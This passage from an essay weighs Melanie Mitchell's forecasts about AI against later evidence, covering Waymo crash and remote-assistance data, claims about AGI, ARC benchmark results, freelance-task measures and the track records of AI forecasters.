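"Just fine" also needs qualification. Waymo took its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer of 2026 and let them back gradually from the end of July. In March one of its cars blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A person would have seen the ambulance, guessed what was going on and moved. The long-tail argument predicts this sort of failure. The Verge Today (2026) points out that such incidents rarely show up in the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government, because nothing collides.

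### Safer than people

Mitchell thought autonomous cars would ultimately be safer than human drivers, whom she called a low bar. She said most accidents with human drivers happen because somebody is drunk or not paying attention, while autonomous cars always pay attention and crash because they aren't intelligent enough.

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in five cities. It calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and total mileage, leaving out freeways and adjusting for the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

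The injury figure depends partly on a correction for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes involving human drivers that police never hear about. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The cars have driven too few miles to show much about deaths alone. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

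In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo's researchers applied similar methods to the first 56.7 million miles, which covered four cities up to January 2025, according to ScienceBlog. They found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Because the researchers work for Waymo, an outside check would be useful.

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published a comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. According to CBT News, it covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's president called the cars safer than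 human drivers "on a limited scale".

The result varies a lot between cities. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* gives a reduction of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and a 4 per cent increase in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own injury data, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the four cities, at 90 per cent. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different kinds of crash over different years, but the gap between their results is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

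Mitchell's point about rear-end collisions is partly right. They account for about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. But Waymo had 88 of them where the human rate implies 169, so their share has grown only because other types of crash fell much further. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the IIHS study, reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. In an ordinary rear-end crash one car hits another, so roughly 85 of the 169 would be cars hit from behind. If Waymo's cars caused only about eight of their 88, they were hit about 80 times. This rough estimate mixes two datasets, but it suggests that other drivers run into a Waymo about as often as into any other car. If needless braking still happens, it doesn't seem to cause many extra injuries.

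Mitchell was right about safety, at least for Waymo on the roads it has chosen, and sooner than "ultimately" implies. Nobody can say the same of Tesla yet. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about four injury crashes in a million miles, too few for a useful comparison.

### Anywhere, and with what kind of mind?

Mitchell also said that full autonomy as the average person imagines it would not arrive "for a very long time", and seven years later it has not. Waymo's service areas covered roughly 4,000 square kilometres in September 2026, according to estimates that Herger reports. That is about 0.05 per cent of the land in the contiguous United States, though the areas include a much larger share of its people. Tesla has said that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, may reach private buyers by the end of the year. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no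 steering wheel*, objects that buyers would not be able to use it.

Mitchell gave no date, so her claim can't fail on any particular day, and seven years isn't very long. Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to 13 between February and September 2026. If that trend continued, most large American cities would have robotaxis fairly soon. Money may slow the expansion. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Mitchell expected legal and other obstacles besides AI, so a slow rollout only partly reflects what machines can do.

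Mitchell thought fully autonomous driving would take so long because dealing with any situation that comes up "does require kind of full human intelligence", although she added that even people sometimes fall short. A little later, she said yes when Fridman suggested that it requires engineers to build in common sense. This ties cars to her timelines for human-level AI, because if Level 5 needs full human intelligence, it can't arrive much before human-level AI does.

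The same reasoning limits what we can conclude from the missed dates. The delayed cars were Level 4, which Mitchell says doesn't require full common sense. Their delay shows how long it takes to make a car reliable enough to carry passengers through traffic, where one bad mistake in a million miles may be too many. A system that writes or does mathematics can be useful with a far higher error rate, because someone can check its work before relying on it.

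Waymo's record doesn't refute the claim about common sense, because the cars still rely on people for some of it. When a car's software is uncertain, it can contact a remote worker, who typically answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, even though total mileage had risen by 18 per cent. If the fleet were steadily learning to handle rare situations, one might expect that rate to fall. But two quarters are too few to judge by, and the service was also changing, as freeway trips resumed and cars perhaps prepared for new areas. Not every request for help involves common sense, and the data don't separate confusing scenes from routine queries.

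The Aeon essay made a stronger claim than the interview, and it has held up less well. Mitchell wrote that a lack of common sense would likely be the major obstacle to wide deployment of fully autonomous cars, and proposed designing machines that learn more like babies before anyone trusts them to drive. Waymo has given tens of millions of rides without such machines, using maps, lidar, cautious driving and a remote team to make up for much of the cars' limited understanding.

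Common sense may also be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2019. Language models have largely caught up with people on written tests of it, though their remaining lapses in vision and consistency would be serious in a driver. If developers can build that knowledge into a car and make it reliable, Mitchell could be wrong that cars able to drive anywhere are a very long way off, even if she is right that they need common sense. The remote-assistance figures should give an early sign of progress, because cars that interpret their surroundings better will need help less often.

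## What Mitchell has said about human-level AI since ChatGPT

Mitchell has discussed human-level AI many times since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She is not known to have given a numerical forecast after 2022, either repeating her 2019 forecast of "more than 100 years" or replacing it.

### From the Munk Debate to OpenAI's o3

At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Mitchell and the AI researcher Yann LeCun opposed the motion that AI research poses an existential threat. Shortly beforehand, she told The Hub (2023) that she did not expect AI "in any near future" to become capable and autonomous enough to replace everything people do. She also said there was no way she could answer a question about AI 500 years from now. In 2019 she had suggested that human-level AI might take 500 years, so she had become less willing to predict, though she did not suggest an earlier date.

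Mitchell doubted that AI would replace humans soon because humans are such a big part of what AI is, and she saw no evidence that this would soon change. Asked how human and machine intelligence differ, she said that people learn a great deal by acting on the world, and that much of this knowledge is never written down. Language models learn passively from text, so she did not think they could have the kind of knowledge people have. Yoshua Bengio, who spoke for the motion, agreed that something was missing but thought researchers might need a few years or decades to find it. He had changed his mind about the danger partly because scaling up computing and data had achieved so much without new scientific ideas.

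In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?*, a critic of Mitchell's side wrote that she relied mainly on the failed forecasts of the 1960s in the debate. If so, she chose one of her weaker arguments, because those failures don't show whether human-level AI is now near or far off.

Mitchell (2024) discussed how AGI is defined in a March column for Science, *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*. The founders of AI had wanted machines that could do everything people do. Researchers then found that folding laundry was harder to automate than chess, and narrowed the goal to "cognitive tasks". Demis Hassabis of DeepMind defines AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.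 Mitchell quoted a forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, linking to an interview with Shane Legg, but gave no estimate of her own. She thought only long-term research on the principles of intelligence would settle what AGI means and what its consequences would be.

She also recalled that scholars had once wrongly expected chess, translation and conversation to require general intelligence. Mitchell takes this to show that intelligence is more complex than researchers expect. But it also shows that people who think an ability requires general intelligence can greatly overestimate how long machines will take to acquire it.

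In the same column she doubted that an AI system could quickly make itself superhuman by improving its own software. People can't easily re-engineer their brains, and she thought an intelligent machine probably wouldn't have easy access to its software either. The comparison leaves out the most obvious route, which is that an AI system can work on its successor as human engineers do, by writing code and running experiments, without special access to its own workings.

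In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model did very well on a test that Mitchell liked, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), by the computer scientist François Chollet. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid being transformed, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell (2024) called o3's performance "quite amazing". The model attempted each puzzle several times and returned its most common answer, scoring 75.7 per cent with six attempts and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. Earlier estimates put average human performance at about 85 per cent on somewhat easier puzzles.

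Mitchell had reservations about the result because ARC should need little training and little computing power. OpenAI had tuned o3 on 300 of the published puzzles, and the higher score was estimated to cost several thousand dollars per puzzle. She wanted to know whether o3 had found abstract rules that it could use elsewhere. A better test, she wrote, would have more hidden puzzles, limits on cost, and variations on each puzzle and concept.

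A later version, ARC-AGI-3, meets some of these demands. It puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so the system has to work out the goal itself. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. This is good evidence that a model can learn something new efficiently, but not that it can transfer a concept to a quite different domain. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

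### Predictions about AGI and a possible winter in 2025

On the radio in January 2025, Mitchell said she was not fond of the term AGI because it had almost lost any rigorous meaning. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), the host asked whether making these systems more self-aware would take another breakthrough. She thought "a couple breakthroughs" were necessary, one to make the systems more trustworthy and aware of what they know, and another in understanding what intelligence is. Her answer is not directly comparable to the "100 Nobel prizes" she quoted in 2019, because she was responding to a question about self-awareness and not counting every discovery still to come.

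She did make one prediction for the year, that people would try to redefine AGI "into existence" by declaring that whatever they had at the end of 2025 was clearly AGI. The most prominent declarations came about nine months late, in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four scholars at its San Diego campus also argued in Nature that AGI was already here.

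Mitchell was largely right that people would say this, but they didn't necessarily redefine anything to do so. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some older definitions several years ago. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI was here because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

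Mitchell came closest to predicting another AI winter during a public discussion with Arvind Narayanan at Princeton in March 2025. According to the transcript (Narayanan and Mitchell, in *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*), she said the moment felt like the situations that had led to past winters. Investment was huge, she said, but companies such as OpenAI were spending more to run their products than users paid. She also said "who knows what's coming".

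Bill Gates's recent prediction that AI would replace doctors and teachers within a decade reminded Mitchell of the hopes for expert systems in the 1980s. She was sceptical of such predictions from people like Gates and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The analogy with expert systems is weaker than it looks, because language models learn from examples rather than interviews with specialists, and can pick up patterns that nobody has stated as a rule.

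At Princeton she also said that current systems lacked both metacognition (awareness of how reliable one's own thinking is) and memory of their own experiences. The memory problem seems to be partly an engineering one, since Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning.

In *How Your Cheese-Powered Baby Trounces AI* (Nordell, June 2025), Mitchell said that today's AI would have been "unimaginable" in the 1980s. She expected people and machines to advance science together, but did not think machines alone would produce much new understanding. The mathematics of autumn 2026 is evidence against this if a correct proof counts as understanding, but she probably meant human understanding. She later told Quanta Magazine that she had once asked a panel on AI in science whether AI would help people understand the world, and that the panellists replied, "Why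 should we care about that?"

On 15 September 2025, Mitchell published "Magical Thinking on AI" in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, in reply to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had warned of an approaching superintelligence. According to The Decoder's article *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*, she answered that his claims lacked scientific evidence and that training data explained examples such as an AI "teaching itself" a new language. Her objections weaken Friedman's case for an early date but aren't evidence for a late one.

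### What changed by 2026

In March 2026 Mitchell told Riley that people in AI disagreed strongly about timelines, and about whether scaling up current systems would be enough or the field needed something new. She took this as a sign of how uncertain everything was. She still doubted that language models had adequate world models, the internal pictures of how things work that people use to deal with unfamiliar situations. But she said they did not "yet" have that capacity, whereas in 2023 she did not think they could have the kind of knowledge people have. One word in a conversation is only slight evidence that she changed her mind, though it fits with her softer position on whether intelligence needs a body.

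In the Quanta interview, recorded in July, she was openly astonished at how far training on human data had gone. She had already said at Princeton that even she was surprised by what models could learn from language alone. Her son, who is taking a doctorate in machine learning, worries that AI will soon do all the research in the field and improve itself. Asked whether she would choose the same career today, she wondered if she would share his worry and said she didn't know. Her host, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, suggested that they might know in five years. In 2019 she had put human-level AI more than a century away, and it seems unlikely that she would have taken the same worry so seriously then.

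She has been much more consistent about evidence. To show how easily people misread clever behaviour, she told Quanta about Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading people's faces, because he failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Mitchell wants researchers to test AI with the same suspicion, by running control experiments, varying the questions, repeating each other's studies and learning from failures. She also hopes that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, will show what these systems can and can't do.

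These methods can show whether a model has a particular ability, but not which abilities, at what level, would qualify as human-level AI. Mitchell has not said what result would convince her that human-level AI had arrived.

### Tasks and jobs

Mitchell also warns against what the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the tyranny of tasks. Researchers describe AI by the tasks it can do, such as summarising an article or passing the bar exam, and people then conclude that it can do the job of anyone who performs those tasks. Mitchell considers this almost a fallacy, because real jobs are open-ended and involve more than a series of well-defined tasks.

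Her example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. As Mitchell remembers it, he expected AI to take all their jobs within five years, and ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. According to the magazine Prospect, he reasoned that AI would obviously outpace human capabilities. That is a claim about skill, and Mitchell accepts that AI can beat doctors on image benchmarks, so Hinton was wrong mainly about the effect on employment. Prospect also reports that he has since withdrawn the forecast, and that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since he made it. One hospital may not represent the whole profession, but this shows that heavy use of AI and more hiring can go together.

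Mitchell applied the same reasoning to mathematics. She did not think that solving all of Paul Erdős's problems would mean "the average person has to fear for their job". An Erdős problem is precisely stated, and anyone with the training can check a proof, while much ordinary work is neither precisely defined nor so easy to check. She accepted, however, that mathematicians' jobs might change quite a bit.

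*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) provides a better test of her distinction. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, which clients had paid for, at least as well as a human professional. In October 2025 the best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

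A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months seriously challenges the view that AI succeeds only at exams and puzzles. Mitchell's distinction still holds, because a paid project is still a task. Other people decide what to commission, describe it and judge the result. An employee may also have to work out what needs doing, notice that a request is mistaken, remember what went wrong last year and take responsibility for errors.

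But the distinction protects some workers better than others. A freelance illustrator's job is much like a series of such projects. If clients could easily tell which results were good enough, they could give every project to the best agent first and hire a person for the other 59 per cent. Otherwise, they would have to pay someone to check all the work, which might cost more than it saved.

### How her earlier forecasts have done

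In 2018 Mitchell was certain that Legg's and Mark Zuckerberg's forecasts would fall short. Legg had expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s. If passing human level means matching people across the whole range of mental abilities, AI had not done so by December 2026, when the best models still trailed people on some visual tests and made more careless mistakes. AI had not met Hassabis's definition either. Nor had it met OpenAI's, if freelance projects are a fair sample of economically valuable work, since the best agent equals professionals on fewer than half of them. Only a looser definition, such as the one Agüera y Arcas and Norvig used, would make Legg right, or even too cautious.

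Zuckerberg's goal for Facebook included better-than-human vision by 2025 at the latest, and missing that target alone means the goal was not met. Mitchell was therefore right on both points, by any demanding definition. But Legg's 2008 forecast may turn out to be much closer than hers. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, his forecast would be off by about five years, while hers of "more than 100 years", counted from 2019, would be off by at least 89.

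In 2019 she claimed that machines were extremely unlikely to reach human level in reading and translation by learning from online data alone. That claim has held up less well. Models now do about as well as people on many written tests, so the claim looks wrong about reading. Mitchell could reply that developers also train models on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers, so they don't learn from online data alone. She now uses ChatGPT for translation and finds it much better than Google Translate, though that doesn't show it equals a good human translator.

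Her 2021 paper also listed "conversational companions" among the long-promised technologies that were proving hard to build. That was a fair description in April 2021, not a forecast. But long delays can end with little warning. People had waited decades for a machine that could hold a conversation, and nineteen months after the paper appeared, anyone with a web browser could use ChatGPT.

In 2021 she also expected the cycle of AI springs and winters to continue. No winter had come by December 2026. In November, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Customers are also paying far more than when she spoke at Princeton, and OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. This only partly answers her worry because those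 figures measure revenue rather than profit. Under her theory, a huge boom would also come before a collapse. Because she set no deadline, another five good years would not disprove her prediction, although a crash in 2028 would seem to confirm it.

### Short-range and long-range forecasts

The revenue figure comes from the writer Benjamin Todd, whose *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and the general public were furthest off. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion only by the end of 2026. AI experts' forecasts were closer but still too slow. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

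Forecasters over this period usually erred by expecting too little progress, the opposite of the mistake Mitchell describes. Company leaders were the exception. They were slightly too optimistic, which gives some support to her doubts about Altman, but their error was far smaller than Herbert Simon's. Todd's results are less decisive than the number of forecasts suggests, because one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress would make nearly all the forecasts too low at once. The results also concern revenue and test scores. Mitchell has always argued that such scores are poor measures of the distance to human-level AI, and a forecaster can underestimate progress on every benchmark and still expect human-level AI too early.

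The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the research group known for the scenario "AI 2027", makes a much bolder forecast. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 per cent chance that AI would replace the best researchers before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which is the process Mitchell's son worries about.

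This forecast can be tested at the end of 2027. Mitchell's forecast that human-level AI is more than 100 years away could be proved wrong at any time, but nobody can confirm it before 2119. Suppose one person gives a 50 per cent chance that AI beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028, and a sceptic gives 1 per cent. If it happens, the odds shift by a factor of 50 in favour of the first person. If it doesn't, they shift by a factor of only about 2 in favour of the sceptic. Reaching 2028 without such AI would therefore be modest evidence for Mitchell's side, but would not show that human-level AI was a century away.
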